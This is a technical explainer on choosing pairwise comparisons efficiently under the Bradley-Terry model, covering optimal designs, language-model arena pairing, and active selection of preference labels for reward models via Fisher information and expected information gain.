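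The chain is the best possible design here by either criterion. When the items are closer together, the best design also includes the outer pair. With evenly spaced items, the D-optimal design excludes the outer pair once the top–bottom gap reaches 2.1 logits, and the A-optimal design excludes it once the gap reaches 2.8. For estimating only the top–bottom difference, comparing that pair directly is best up to 3.3 logits. At a gap of 2.5 logits, these three goals therefore have three different optimal designs.

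### How long a chain should be

Adding more intermediate items across a wide gap brings neighbours closer to even, which might reduce the variance further. The next table shows the variance of an estimated six-logit difference when equally spaced items divide it into steps and each step gets an equal share of N comparisons.

| Steps | Score difference per step (logits) | Win probability per step | Variance of the whole difference |
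|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.998 | 405/N |
| 2 | 3 | 0.953 | 89/N |
| 3 | 2 | 0.881 | 86/N |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 107/N |
| 6 | 1 | 0.731 | 183/N |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 613/N |

One or two intermediate items reduce the variance by almost 80%. Eleven make it larger than direct comparison does, although every pair in that chain is fairly even. (The figure for a single step needs N to be in the thousands, because the weaker item wins only about once in 400 comparisons.)

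Shorter steps make each comparison more informative, up to a maximum of 1/4, but they also add more errors to the sum and leave fewer comparisons for each step. If N comparisons are split equally among k steps across a gap of d logits, the variance of the estimated gap is k²/N divided by the information in one comparison at a difference of d/k. This is smallest when each step is about 2.4 logits, so that the better item of each pair wins 92% of the time. Pairs near 50:50 are therefore a poor choice for measuring a long distance on the scale.

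### What the theory of optimal designs adds

*The semialgebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley–Terry model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2021) proves a general form of the three-item result. A design needs at least m − 1 pairs to connect m items. If a design with only m − 1 pairs is D-optimal, its network is a path, an unbranched line through all the items.

This follows from Kirchhoff's formula. With m − 1 links there is only one way to join all the items, so the determinant is a single product of weights. It is largest when we split the budget equally among the links and choose the links whose values of p(1 − p) have the largest product. If we rank the items by score and cut the ranking at any point, some link has to cross the cut, and the most informative link that can cross it joins the two items next to the cut. Taking that link at every cut gives the path that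 joins each item to its neighbours in the ranking.

This supports comparing near neighbours, but a path is not always the best design. A test for D-optimality also covers designs with more pairs. For each pair, whether or not the design includes it, the test multiplies the information p(1 − p) in one comparison by the variance of the pair's estimated difference under the design and by the total number of comparisons N. The design is D-optimal if no pair's product exceeds m − 1. Röttger and colleagues derive an inequality of this form for each possible choice set, including sets of more than two items.

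In the three-item example the limit is 2. Under the chain, each pair of neighbours gives 0.149 × 13.4 = 2.0, and the outer pair gives 0.045 × 26.8 = 1.2, so the chain passes. The same test shows that, for any number of evenly spaced items, comparing only neighbours is D-optimal if they are at least 1.06 logits apart. At that gap, the better neighbour wins 74% of the time. If the items are closer, the best design also includes pairs that are not neighbours.

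The test also gives a rule for choosing comparisons one at a time. A further comparison of a pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p) × (current variance of the pair's difference), so the best next pair under D-optimality has the largest product of information and current variance. An even pair has the largest p(1 − p), but a less even pair can be the better choice if its difference is poorly measured and the even pair's is already well measured.

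A practical weakness of all these designs is that they depend on the scores the experiment is meant to find. Statisticians call them locally optimal, meaning optimal for one particular set of true scores. Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008), whose preprint was titled *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model*, worked out elementary cases completely and found that the structure of the best design changes substantially with the scores. Kahle and colleagues did the same for four items and used polynomial inequalities to describe the range of scores for which each type of design is best.

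A wrong guess about which item is in the middle can add many comparisons. Suppose we expect scores of 0, 1.5 and 3 but confuse the middle item with the top one. The chain then runs through the top item, linking it to the bottom and middle items. By symmetry, this design needs as many comparisons as the last of the four in the table, which is 82% more than the correct chain. An equal split over all the pairs would need only 18% more than the correct chain and require no guess.

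With many items, though, the equal split can waste most of its comparisons. If the scores are very far apart, almost all the information comes from pairs of neighbours, which make up only m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The equal split uses only 2/m of its comparisons on these pairs, so it can need up to m/2 times as many comparisons as the best design, which is twice as many for four items and five times as many for ten. Röttger and colleagues saw the same trend when they simulated items with randomly drawn scores. As the scores spread out, the D-optimal design used fewer pairs on average and the equal split became less efficient. But in the two real data sets they examined, the original researchers' designs were less efficient than the equal split.

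Graßhoff and Schwabe handle unknown scores with a maximin design, which has the best worst case over all possible scores. A designer who knows something about the items can do better. In *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, Glickman and Jensen developed a Bayesian method that uses prior information about players to pair them in a tournament. They note that the usual designs have no good way to include this information, and that the pairing methods that do use it are often improvised.

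Computation sets another limit. *A Reduced Basis Decomposition Approach to Efficient Data Collection in Pairwise Comparison* (Jiang, Marsh and Seymour, 2025) considers studies in which the researcher fixes all the pairs in advance. Its starting method needs a matrix with a row and a column for every pair of items. With 150 items there are 11,175 pairs, so the matrix has about 125 million entries, and the calculation becomes infeasible beyond roughly that size. The paper proposes an approximation that works for larger studies.

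### Choosing which language models to compare

These designs suit language model arenas, where a user enters a prompt, reads replies from two models and votes for the better one. The operator ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model or a similar rating system to the votes. There are few enough models to make the calculations practical, earlier votes provide rough scores, and the operator decides which two models each user sees.

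Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Battles, More Gain*, propose using Fisher information to choose which models to compare. Arenas often pair models at random or work through every pair, and both methods collect many votes that add little information. The new algorithm looks for the pairs that would most improve the information matrix. One version uses A-optimality to reduce the variance of the ability estimates, and aims to make the scores similarly reliable for all models. The other uses D-optimality to increase the matrix's determinant. The algorithm relies on the estimates being approximately normal even when votes are sparse, which Han and colleagues proved for random pairing. *Fewer Battles, More Gain* reports more information per vote and more reliable results than existing methods on simulated and real data.

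*Inclusion Arena* (2025) describes a platform that collects votes inside real-world apps and uses a simpler rule, "proximity sampling", which pairs only models whose ratings differ by less than a threshold. To justify this rule, the paper calculates the total variance of the ratings, which A-optimality minimizes. Proximity sampling gave a total variance 37% lower than random pairing with 10,000 comparisons and 32% lower with a million. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, random pairing would need about 59% more votes to match it in the first case and 46% more in the second. The calculation assumes that users vote as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so it shows how many votes close pairing can save in principle but doesn't test the rule on human behaviour.

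A narrow threshold makes each vote more informative but weakens the network. If every model in the top group leads every model below by more than the threshold, no vote will connect the two groups, and the size of the gap will remain unknown. If the threshold is just wide enough to connect everything, the top and bottom models may be joined only by a long chain of close pairs, which is a poor way to measure the difference between them.

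*Inclusion Arena* avoids part of this problem by judging its threshold with the inverse of the information matrix, which reflects how the comparisons connect the models. Adding up p(1 − p) over all the votes would miss this, because that total is largest when every vote goes to the single most even pair, which leaves all the other models without a score.

The simple total works better for choosing prompts. *DualEval* (2026), a method that combines arena votes with ordinary benchmark questions, rates each arena prompt by the information a vote on it gives about the two models' abilities, averaged over the pairs of models with a clear winner. If all the models replied equally well to a prompt, the votes would be unpredictable but would provide little information about which model is better in general. *DualEval* therefore measures how strongly the predicted vote depends on the models' abilities,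 as well as how close the vote is likely to be.

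## Reward models that score responses by their features

A ranking of language models has a separate unknown score for each model. A reward model instead calculates a response's score from features, which are numbers that describe the prompt and the response. The unknowns are the weights on those features, so every comparison gives information about the same weights, even if no response appears twice. The features also change which comparisons are most informative, and pairs near 50:50 lose much of their advantage.

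### One comparison and many weights

In the simplest reward model, the score of a response is a weighted sum of its features. Let x be the feature difference, the features of the first response minus those of the second. The score difference is then

d = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where the w's are the weights. As Liu and colleagues explain, the features usually come from inside a language model, and estimating the weights is a logistic regression on feature differences. The number of features is 768 for the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 for Mistral 7B and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA.

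The log-likelihood of one answer is still y d − log(1 + e^d), and its slope with respect to d is still y − p. Raising the weight w₁ by a small amount raises d by x₁ times that amount, so the slope with respect to w₁ is (y − p)x₁. The variance of y − p is p(1 − p). One comparison therefore adds p(1 − p)x₁² to the first diagonal entry of the information matrix and p(1 − p)x₁x₂ to the entry that links the first two weights. In matrix notation, it adds

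p(1 − p) xx′,

where xx′ is the table of all products of two entries of x. The network matrix for ranked items is a special case, in which x has a 1 for the first item, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose one feature records whether a response cites a source and another gives its length in hundreds of words. The first response cites a source and has 300 words, and the second cites none and has 200, so their feature difference is x = (1, 1). An annotator's choice between them gives information about w₁ + w₂, the combined effect of a citation and a hundred extra words, but not about w₁ − w₂, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the score difference d unchanged. Separating the two effects takes a second pair whose feature difference is not a multiple of (1, 1). A reward model with 4,096 weights needs 4,096 comparisons with linearly independent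 feature differences before its information matrix has an inverse.

Two responses with the same features have x = 0, whether or not their text is identical. Their score difference is zero whatever the weights are, so the win probability is one half and p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 1/4. But every entry of xx′ is zero, so any number of such comparisons would add no information about the weights.

A feature that both responses share also drops out. When both answer the same prompt, anything that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, contributes nothing to x. Liu and colleagues note more generally that comparisons can determine the weights only along directions that affect score differences.

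### The best gap for measuring a weight

With a single feature, the information about its weight w is

I(w) = x² p(1 − p).

The factor x² grows with the feature difference, because a given error in w changes d more when x is large. A larger difference also moves the pair further from even, which reduces p(1 − p). The table shows the combined effect when the true weight is 1, so that x equals the score difference in logits. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed for a standard error of 10% of the weight.

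| Feature difference x | Win probability p | p(1 − p) | Information about w | Comparisons for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.249 | 0.002 | about 40,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.235 | 0.059 | 1,702 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.420 | 238 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.076 | 0.439 | 228 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.407 | 246 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.283 | 354 |
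| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.089 | 1,126 |

The information peaks where d(2p − 1) = 2, at a score difference of about 2.40 logits and a win probability of about 0.92. The same condition determined the best step length for a chain of items. The peak is broad enough that any difference between about 1.6 and 3.5 logits gives at least 80% of the maximum.

For a weight w, the best feature difference is 2.40/w, so a designer has to guess w before choosing pairs to measure it. If the true weight is twice the guess, the pairs are 4.8 logits apart and the experiment needs 2.4 times as many comparisons as the best design. If the true weight is half the guess, they are 1.2 logits apart and it needs 1.7 times as many. A designer who is unsure of w is therefore safer choosing pairs that are slightly too close.

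A similar result holds for the overall scale of the weights, with any number of features. If all the weights are multiplied by a factor c, the information about c, at c = 1, is d²p(1 − p), which is again largest at 2.40 logits. It is zero at d = 0, however different the two responses are. A data set containing only exactly even pairs therefore gives no information about the scale, and its information matrix has a determinant of zero however varied the pairs are. Pairs 0.2 logits apart give some information, but measuring the scale to within 10% would take at least 10,000 of them.

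The scale describes how consistently annotators follow the scores. In *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, Li and Xu (2026) note that doubling both the weights and the random noise in people's judgements leaves every choice probability unchanged, so only the ratio of the two can be estimated from the answers. Doubling every score keeps responses in the same order, so the scale doesn't affect ranking. But when a developer trains a language model against the reward, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

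Annotators may also favour whichever response they see first. We can allow for this with a constant b, so that

d = b + wx,

and estimate b and w together. Near-even pairs are the most informative about b, since its coefficient is always 1, while pairs 2.40 logits apart are the most informative about w when b is known. The D-optimal design for both is a compromise. It splits the comparisons equally between d = 1.54 and d = −1.54, where the first response wins with probability 0.82 and 0.18. (For an equal split between d and −d, the determinant is proportional to the square of d p(1 − p), which is largest where d(2p − 1) = 1.) If there turns out to be no position bias, a developer can achieve this design by showing the same pairs half the time in each order. Identical responses, which give no information about w, do give information about b.

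When the feature difference x is fixed, near-even comparisons are still best, because xx′ is constant and only p(1 − p) can vary. This is the case in an adaptive Rasch test, where the person's ability always has a coefficient of 1 and the tester can change the question's difficulty without affecting that coefficient. When questions also differ in discrimination, discrimination takes the role of x, which is why Eggen and Verschoor's program did so much worse when it selected questions only to make the contest even. In a reward model, choosing different responses usually changes both x and p. Under D-optimality, the most even pair is the best choice among pairs whose score differences are currently equally uncertain.

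### Choosing from a pool of four pairs

Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and a developer can choose from four pairs.

| Pair | Feature difference x | Score difference d | Win probability p | Sum of the diagonal of p(1 − p)xx′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.005 |
| 2 | (2, −2) | 0 | 0.500 | 2.000 |
| 3 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.186 |
| 4 | (3, 3) | 6 | 0.998 | 0.044 |

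Uncertainty sampling, which selects the pairs predicted closest to 50:50 for labeling, ranks pairs 1 and 2 equally because both are exactly even. But pair 2 gives 400 times as much information because its feature difference is 20 times as large. The two responses in pair 2 are very different but have strengths that cancel out, whereas those in pair 1 are almost the same.

If the developer buys pair 2 first, the determinant is still zero, because one comparison cannot determine two weights. Uncertainty sampling would then add pair 1 or repeat pair 2. Either way the determinant stays at zero, because both pairs give information only about w₁ − w₂. The developer would learn nothing about w₁ + w₂, however many of these labels they bought.

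D-optimality leads to pair 3. For two comparisons, the determinant is the product of their values of p(1 − p), multiplied by the square of the determinant of their feature differences. With pairs 2 and 3 it is

0.25 × 0.149 × 3² = 0.34,

and with pairs 2 and 4 it is

0.25 × 0.00247 × 12² = 0.09.

A rule that ignores p(1 − p) and selects only for large, varied feature differences would compare 3² with 12² and add pair 4. The annotator would almost certainly choose the first response in that pair, and there is an 88% chance that they would choose it every time in 50 comparisons. In that case, w₁ + w₂ would have no finite estimate.

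The information matrix for pairs 2 and 4 has an inverse, so you can't detect this failure from the matrix alone. Li and Xu emphasize the same gap between the expected information and the answers an experimenter actually gets. For a fixed set of questions, they work out how many answers are enough for a finite estimate to exist with high probability. They also prove that, when score differences stay within a known bound, the information matrix sets a limit on the accuracy of any estimate from a finite number of answers. So the matrix is still useful for choosing pairs when there are too few answers for the usual large-sample formulas.

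### When the best question offers two identical options

Robotics researchers ran into the problem of identical pairs before language models made reward models common. A robot can learn how a person wants it to move by showing two possible movements and asking which is better. The score of a movement is again a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. One popular method, volume removal, chose the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate sets of weights.

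With two options, the expected volume removed is 2P(1 − P), where P is the win probability averaged over the weights that are still plausible. This is largest for the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to 50:50, so volume removal amounts to uncertainty sampling. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that a question with two identical options is a global optimum of this rule, because showing the same movement twice makes P exactly 1/2.

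In one example, a robot can reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, and at the start every speed is equally likely to be the one the person prefers. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second divides the possibilities in half, but few people could see the difference. Asking about 2 or 8 metres per second divides them at the same point, and someone whose ideal speed is 7 could answer easily. The predicted probability is one half for both questions, but with the second, the uncertainty comes from not knowing the person's taste, and the answer will resolve it.

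Volume removal had nevertheless worked reasonably well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to imperfect optimization. The search for a question tends to stop at a local optimum, which may be much more informative than the global one.

Their replacement rule picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the weights. Identical options score zero, the lowest possible value. They compared the two rules in four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, using 100 randomly drawn sets of weights and a pool of 500,000 possible questions. Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning of the weights in every task, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers.

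Allowing the answer "about equal" helped volume removal because the answers were no longer all equally likely when the two options were identical. Under the simulation settings, a user shown identical options would say "about equal" 46% of the time and choose each option 27% of the time. Learning was still faster with information gain.

They also tested the rules on people, with 15 participants in the simulated tasks and 12 using a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule produced which questions. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier, and volume removal produced several questions whose options they could not tell apart. In the two tasks where they later compared the behaviour the robot had learned, they preferred the version trained with information gain. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*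 (2022) says volume removal fails because it is based only on how uncertain the robot is about the answer.

### Rules that look only at the features

Some earlier designs had the opposite weakness, since they used xx′ and left out p(1 − p). Guo, Tian and colleagues, in *Experimental Design Under the Bradley-Terry Model* (2018), compared four ways of choosing pairs for an expert to label:

- mutual information, which is the expected information gain from the whole set of answers
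- entropy, which is uncertainty sampling
- a Fisher information rule that includes p(1 − p)
- a covariance rule, which they describe as D-optimal, that maximizes the determinant of the summed xx′ and leaves out p(1 − p)

They tested the four rules on 100 retinal images from premature babies. Each image had 156 features, such as how wide and twisted its blood vessels were, and five experts had compared pairs of images by disease severity. They began with 40 ordinary diagnoses and added up to 100 comparisons. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one.

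Uncertainty sampling did significantly worse than choosing pairs at random, especially at predicting the diagnosis that a committee of experts had agreed on. The covariance rule raised the AUC for that diagnosis by as much as 3.4%. Mutual information did best up to 15 comparisons, but the researchers stopped there because the computation it required grew exponentially with the number of pairs. On a second data set, of people's sushi rankings, uncertainty sampling and the Fisher rule were barely better than random selection at predicting comparisons and no better at predicting whether an item was popular.

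In simulated data, by contrast, uncertainty sampling usually beat random choice. With 20 features, 15 added comparisons and the least noisy starting labels, the AUC for predicting comparisons was 0.828 for random choice, 0.849 for uncertainty sampling, 0.857 for the covariance rule and 0.862 for mutual information. One possible reason is that the simulated features were independent random numbers, so two items with equal scores still tended to have very different features, whereas two retinas with equal predicted severity may look alike. Another possible reason is that 40 diagnoses are too few to estimate 156 weights well, so the pairs that seemed even may not have been.

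The covariance rule is justified if we replace the logistic regression with a linear one, because its matrix is then the Fisher information (Guo, Dy and colleagues, 2019, *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*). The linear model treats p(1 − p) as a constant. That is a reasonable approximation for pairs within one logit of even, where p(1 − p) only falls from 0.25 to 0.197, but it overstates the information from the fourth pair in the pool above by a factor of about 100.

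Leaving out p also lets the researcher choose every pair before collecting any answers, and it prevents errors in the estimated weights from distorting the choice. The calculation is also fast with the method described in the 2019 paper, which can choose from more than 100 million pairs with 400 features in under an hour. A straightforward version of the same algorithm takes over ten days.

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) extend this kind of design from pairs to lists in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*. They represent each list as a matrix whose columns are the feature differences between its items, and look for the mix of lists that minimizes the largest prediction error over all the lists. They generalize a classical theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz to show that the mix with the largest determinant achieves this. As in the covariance rule, the choice doesn't depend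 on the predicted answers.

### Using both factors in a neural reward model

*Active Reward Modeling* (Shen and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) combines the two factors and tests the result on language-model responses.

Their reward model is a neural network, so its score is a weighted sum of the last layer's inputs rather than of the original features. They therefore treat those inputs as the features, calculate p with the current model, and apply the formula p(1 − p)xx′ to the last layer's weights. After the new labels arrive, they retrain the whole network, including the layers that produce the features. The last layer has only 64 weights in the main experiments, which keeps the information matrix small.

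Choosing the best 500 pairs out of 20,000 is still a hard problem, because the value of each pair depends on which others are in the batch. Shen and colleagues approximate the solution by starting from the determinant for all the candidates together and calculating, for each pair, how much it would fall if that pair had slightly less weight. The pairs with the largest falls form the batch. This ranks each pair by its p(1 − p) multiplied by the variance that its score difference would have if annotators labelled every candidate. The approximation is fast, but it scores each pair separately, so near duplicates can enter the same batch.

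They compared eight selection rules:

| Rule | Pairs it selects |
|---|---|
| Random | Any pairs, with equal probability |
| Uncertainty sampling | Pairs with a predicted win probability closest to one half |
| Maximum difference | Pairs with the largest predicted score difference |
| Design matrix | Pairs with large and varied feature differences, ignoring p |
| Coreset | A small set that should train nearly the same model as the full set |
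| BatchBALD | The batch with the largest expected information gain about the network |
| D-optimal | The batch with the largest determinant of p(1 − p)xx′, summed over its pairs |
| Past-aware D-optimal | The same, including the information from earlier batches |

In a small example with two-dimensional points, uncertainty sampling paired points with nearly equal scores, while the maximum-difference rule paired extreme points with many others. D-optimal selection chose varied pairs and often compared several points with the same anchor point.

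For the main tests, Shen and colleagues used responses from the language models Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B to prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data sets. The training data had 40,000 prompts with ten responses each. In each round, they drew 500 prompts, which gave 22,500 possible pairs of responses to the same prompt, and applied the selection rules to a random 20,000 of them. Batches ranged from 125 to 1,000 pairs. Existing reward models replaced human annotators, which made it practical to repeat each experiment five times.

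The researchers tested each trained reward model on 2,000 new prompts with 500 responses each. They measured how closely the model's ranking of each prompt's responses matched the simulated annotator's ranking, and how highly the annotator scored the model's top-ranked response.

The two D-optimal rules outperformed the others, including uncertainty sampling, on both data sets, and their results varied less between repetitions. Smaller batches improved the D-optimal rules further because the developers could update the estimates of p and the features more often. Batch size had no clear effect on the other rules.

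Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. All the rules then needed fewer labels to reach a given accuracy. Uncertainty sampling improved the most, although the D-optimal rules remained ahead. The formula suggests why. Ten responses from one model to one prompt are often alike, so the most even pairs among them tend to have small feature differences, while two responses to different prompts can have equal scores and very different features. Comparisons across prompts also give information about features that depend only on the prompt, which cancel when both responses answer the same prompt.

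Comparisons between responses to different prompts may be harder to collect from people. An annotator would have to decide, for instance, whether a recipe answers one user's request better than a poem answers another's. Shen and colleagues note that such comparisons make sense if a single scale of scores covers all the prompts, and that the scores might change too abruptly between prompts for one comparison to help with another. Their simulated annotators meet the first condition because a reward model scores every response on the same scale. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about which pairs to choose when annotators have consistent scores, but much less evidence about human annotators.

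The method also depends on good features. If the last layer does not capture the qualities annotators care about, a large feature difference may have little to do with their choices. Shen and colleagues suggest that the method works because a language model's internal features already have a nearly linear relationship with the score.

### A test with human labels

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, tested several selection rules on Anthropic's human preference labels. They used fixed features from Gemma 2 and trained only the final weights. Each rule selected 50 pairs at a time. They measured how often each reward model predicted the human's choice on held-out pairs and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data.

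D-optimal selection performed well at first but improved slowly towards the end. Uncertainty sampling started behind but later caught up with the best rule in the test. It did better here than Shen and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the goals differed. A reward model can predict every choice correctly with imprecise scores, as long as it gets the sign of each score difference right.

Zhao and Jun designed a rule for this goal that calculates a confidence interval for each pair's score difference and selects the pair whose interval extends furthest past zero on its shorter side. A pair with an interval from 1 to 5 logits needs no more labels, even though its difference is poorly measured, because the first response is almost certainly better. The sign is still uncertain for a well-measured pair with an interval from −0.3 to 0.5. D-optimal selection would tend to favour the first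 pair if its p(1 − p) were not too small.

They calculate how many labels this can save in one artificial case. Each of n pairs depends on its own weight, and all the score differences are 1 logit except one, which is a much smaller amount e. A rule that keeps all the intervals equally narrow needs a number of labels proportional to n/e², while the new rule needs a number proportional to n + 1/e². With n = 100 and e = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 10,000 labels against 200.

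On the human data, the new rule predicted choices more accurately than all five alternatives. It started about as well as D-optimal selection and finished about as well as uncertainty sampling. Zhao and Jun say that D-optimal selection slowed down because it made no use of the answers, but their formula for it calculates p(1 − p) from the current estimates, which depend on the answers. Their confidence-interval argument explains the slowdown more convincingly, since D-optimal selection keeps improving the precision of scores after the better response is already clear.

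They also used the reward models to choose the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The new rule again did better on average, but its advantage over D-optimal selection was smaller than its advantage over some other rules, and some confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero.

The new rule uses labels on close pairs only when it is still unclear which response has the higher reward. Its objective also gives the same weight to misranking two responses 0.1 logits apart as to misranking two that are 3 logits apart, though the second mistake is far more serious for a developer who mainly wants to avoid bad responses.

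## A predicted probability of one half: a known tie or ignorance

Uncertainty sampling selects pairs with a predicted win probability near one half, but a reward model can make that prediction for two different reasons. If annotators have compared two responses a hundred times and split 50 to 50, the developer knows that the scores are almost equal, and the pair is a known tie. The model may also predict one half because the two responses are unlike anything annotators have compared before, which leaves it no basis for favouring either, even though one could be much better than the other.

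Fisher information is calculated at a given score difference d, and at d = 0 it is 0.25 units per answer for both pairs. But the developer already knows more about the known tie. The hundred answers on that pair supplied 25 units, for a standard error of 0.2 logits, and another answer lowers the error only to 0.199. If the developer's uncertainty about the unfamiliar pair has a standard deviation of 2 logits, the developer starts with only 0.25 units of information about it, and a single answer roughly doubles that.

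### Expected information gain

To compare the two pairs, we need a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. The entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. A fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats (one bit), and an 80:20 answer has 0.500 nats.

The expected information gain from a comparison is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy that would remain if we knew the scores. For an exactly known tie, the answer would be just as unpredictable if we knew the scores, so the gain is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0 nats. For an unfamiliar pair, suppose the score difference d is equally likely to be 3 or −3. The predicted probability is still one half, with an entropy of 0.693. If we knew d, we could predict the answer with 95% confidence, and the remaining entropy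 would be 0.191. The expected gain is therefore 0.693 − 0.191 = 0.502 nats.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, named this rule BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It selects questions on which the plausible sets of scores make confident but conflicting predictions.

The definition concerns the entropy of answers, whereas the developer wants to reduce uncertainty about the scores. Bayes' rule connects the two:

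P(scores | answer) / P(scores) = P(answer | scores) / P(answer).

If we take the logarithm of both sides and average over all plausible scores and answers, the left side becomes the average reduction in entropy about the scores, and the right side becomes the difference defined above. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) gives the same derivation line by line. The right side is much easier to compute, because the left side would require updating the whole model for every possible answer to every candidate question and then measuring the entropy of thousands of weights.

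Uncertainty sampling and BALD differ only because real answers are noisy. If annotators always chose the response with the higher score, no entropy would remain once we knew the scores, and the two rules would be the same. In one of their artificial data sets, Houlsby and colleagues placed a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Uncertainty sampling did poorly there because it favors answers that are hard to predict, whether from noise or ignorance. It matched BALD on a data set without noise and on many real data sets, which suggests that the real ones contained little noise. Preference labels contain a lot of noise, especially on close pairs.

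### An approximation built on Fisher information

Expected information gain has a simple approximate formula that uses p(1 − p). Suppose our current knowledge of d follows a normal distribution with variance v, the square of its standard error. The information we already have is then 1/v. One more answer adds p(1 − p), so the new variance is

v_new = 1 / (1/v + p(1 − p)) = v / (1 + p(1 − p)v).

The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant. Subtracting the new entropy from the old one gives

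expected information gain ≈ ½ ln(1 + p(1 − p)v).

The table compares this formula with the exact gain, which we can find numerically if d is normally distributed. Here p is the win probability when d equals its mean.

| Pair | p | Variance v | Gain by the formula (nats) | Exact gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tie | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Fairly uncertain 80:20 pair | 0.8 | 1 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
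| Unfamiliar pair | 0.5 | 4 | 0.347 | 0.231 |
| Very unfamiliar pair | 0.5 | 16 | 0.805 | 0.402 |

An answer about the 80:20 pair is worth about fifteen times as much as one about the known tie, although its p(1 − p) is smaller. By the formula, an 80:20 pair only needs more than 1.56 times the variance of an even pair (0.25/0.16) to be the better choice, and a 90:10 pair needs about 2.8 times the variance.

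A further comparison multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by some factor, and the approximate gain is half the logarithm of that factor. The gain therefore ranks single comparisons exactly as D-optimality does. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) derives the general matrix form. In a reward model, v already includes the feature difference x, so we don't need a separate factor for x. If two responses have identical features, v and the gain are both zero.

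The formula is crude when v is large. A yes-or-no answer can provide at most ln 2 (0.693) nats of information, yet the formula gives 0.805 for the very unfamiliar pair, twice the exact figure. It still ranks the even pairs correctly, but it can exaggerate the advantage of an unfamiliar pair over others. *Feedback Coding for Active Learning* (2021) adapts Houlsby's more accurate approximation to the logistic curve. This version subtracts two entropies directly, so it stays within the limit.

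In a full neural network, unlike a Bradley-Terry model with fixed features, the curvature of the log-likelihood generally depends on which answer the annotator gives. The derivation then needs a further approximation, such as replacing the average prediction of all plausible models with a single model's prediction. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* warns that this probably fails when there is little data, which is when a developer most needs help choosing comparisons.

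We also can't add up the gains of a batch of pairs as if they were independent. For ten labels on one even pair with v = 1, the formula gives a total gain of 0.63 nats, but adding ten separate gains would give 1.12. Near duplicates cause the same problem. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that people usually applied BALD by taking the questions with the highest individual scores, and it scores the batch as a whole instead.

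### Estimating the variance in a neural reward model

A reward model normally gives one score per response and no variance. The most common remedy is an ensemble, a group of models that developers train with different random starting weights or different samples of the labels. If the models agree about a pair, the developer treats its score difference as known. In this invented example, five models score two pairs:

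| Pair | Score differences from the five models | Average prediction | Expected information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known tie | −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |
| Unfamiliar pair | −2, −1.5, 0, 1.5, 2 | 0.50 | 0.218 |

We calculate the last column by converting each score difference to a win probability, then subtracting the average entropy of the five probabilities from the entropy of their average. The result is nearly 90 times as large for the unfamiliar pair, although both pairs have the same average prediction.

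Training five large reward models takes a lot of compute, so developers often train several small output networks on top of one shared language model. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) do this in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a system for collecting preference data. They keep the language model fixed and use the standard deviation of the networks' scores for each response as its uncertainty. This can overstate the uncertainty about a comparison, because comparisons do not determine the zero of the scale. One network may score every response 5 logits higher than another, even though both make the same prediction for every comparison. Unless training removes such shifts, it is safer to calculate the variance, across networks, of the difference between the two responses' scores.

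A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of v. Even if its members were independent draws from the right normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for v would run from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate with five members, and from 0.77 to 1.35 times with a hundred. Searching a large pool for the highest variance makes this worse, because it tends to select overestimates. Among 20,000 known ties that all have a true variance of 0.04, the highest estimate from five members would typically be about 0.25, about six times the true value. A developer could then label known ties in the belief that they were unfamiliar pairs.

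The other common method treats only the last layer's weights as unknown, as Shen and colleagues do. The inverse of the information matrix for those weights gives an approximate table of variances and covariances, V. The variance of a pair's score difference is

v = x′Vx.

Before there are enough labels for the information matrix to have an inverse, a developer can add a prior variance for the weights.

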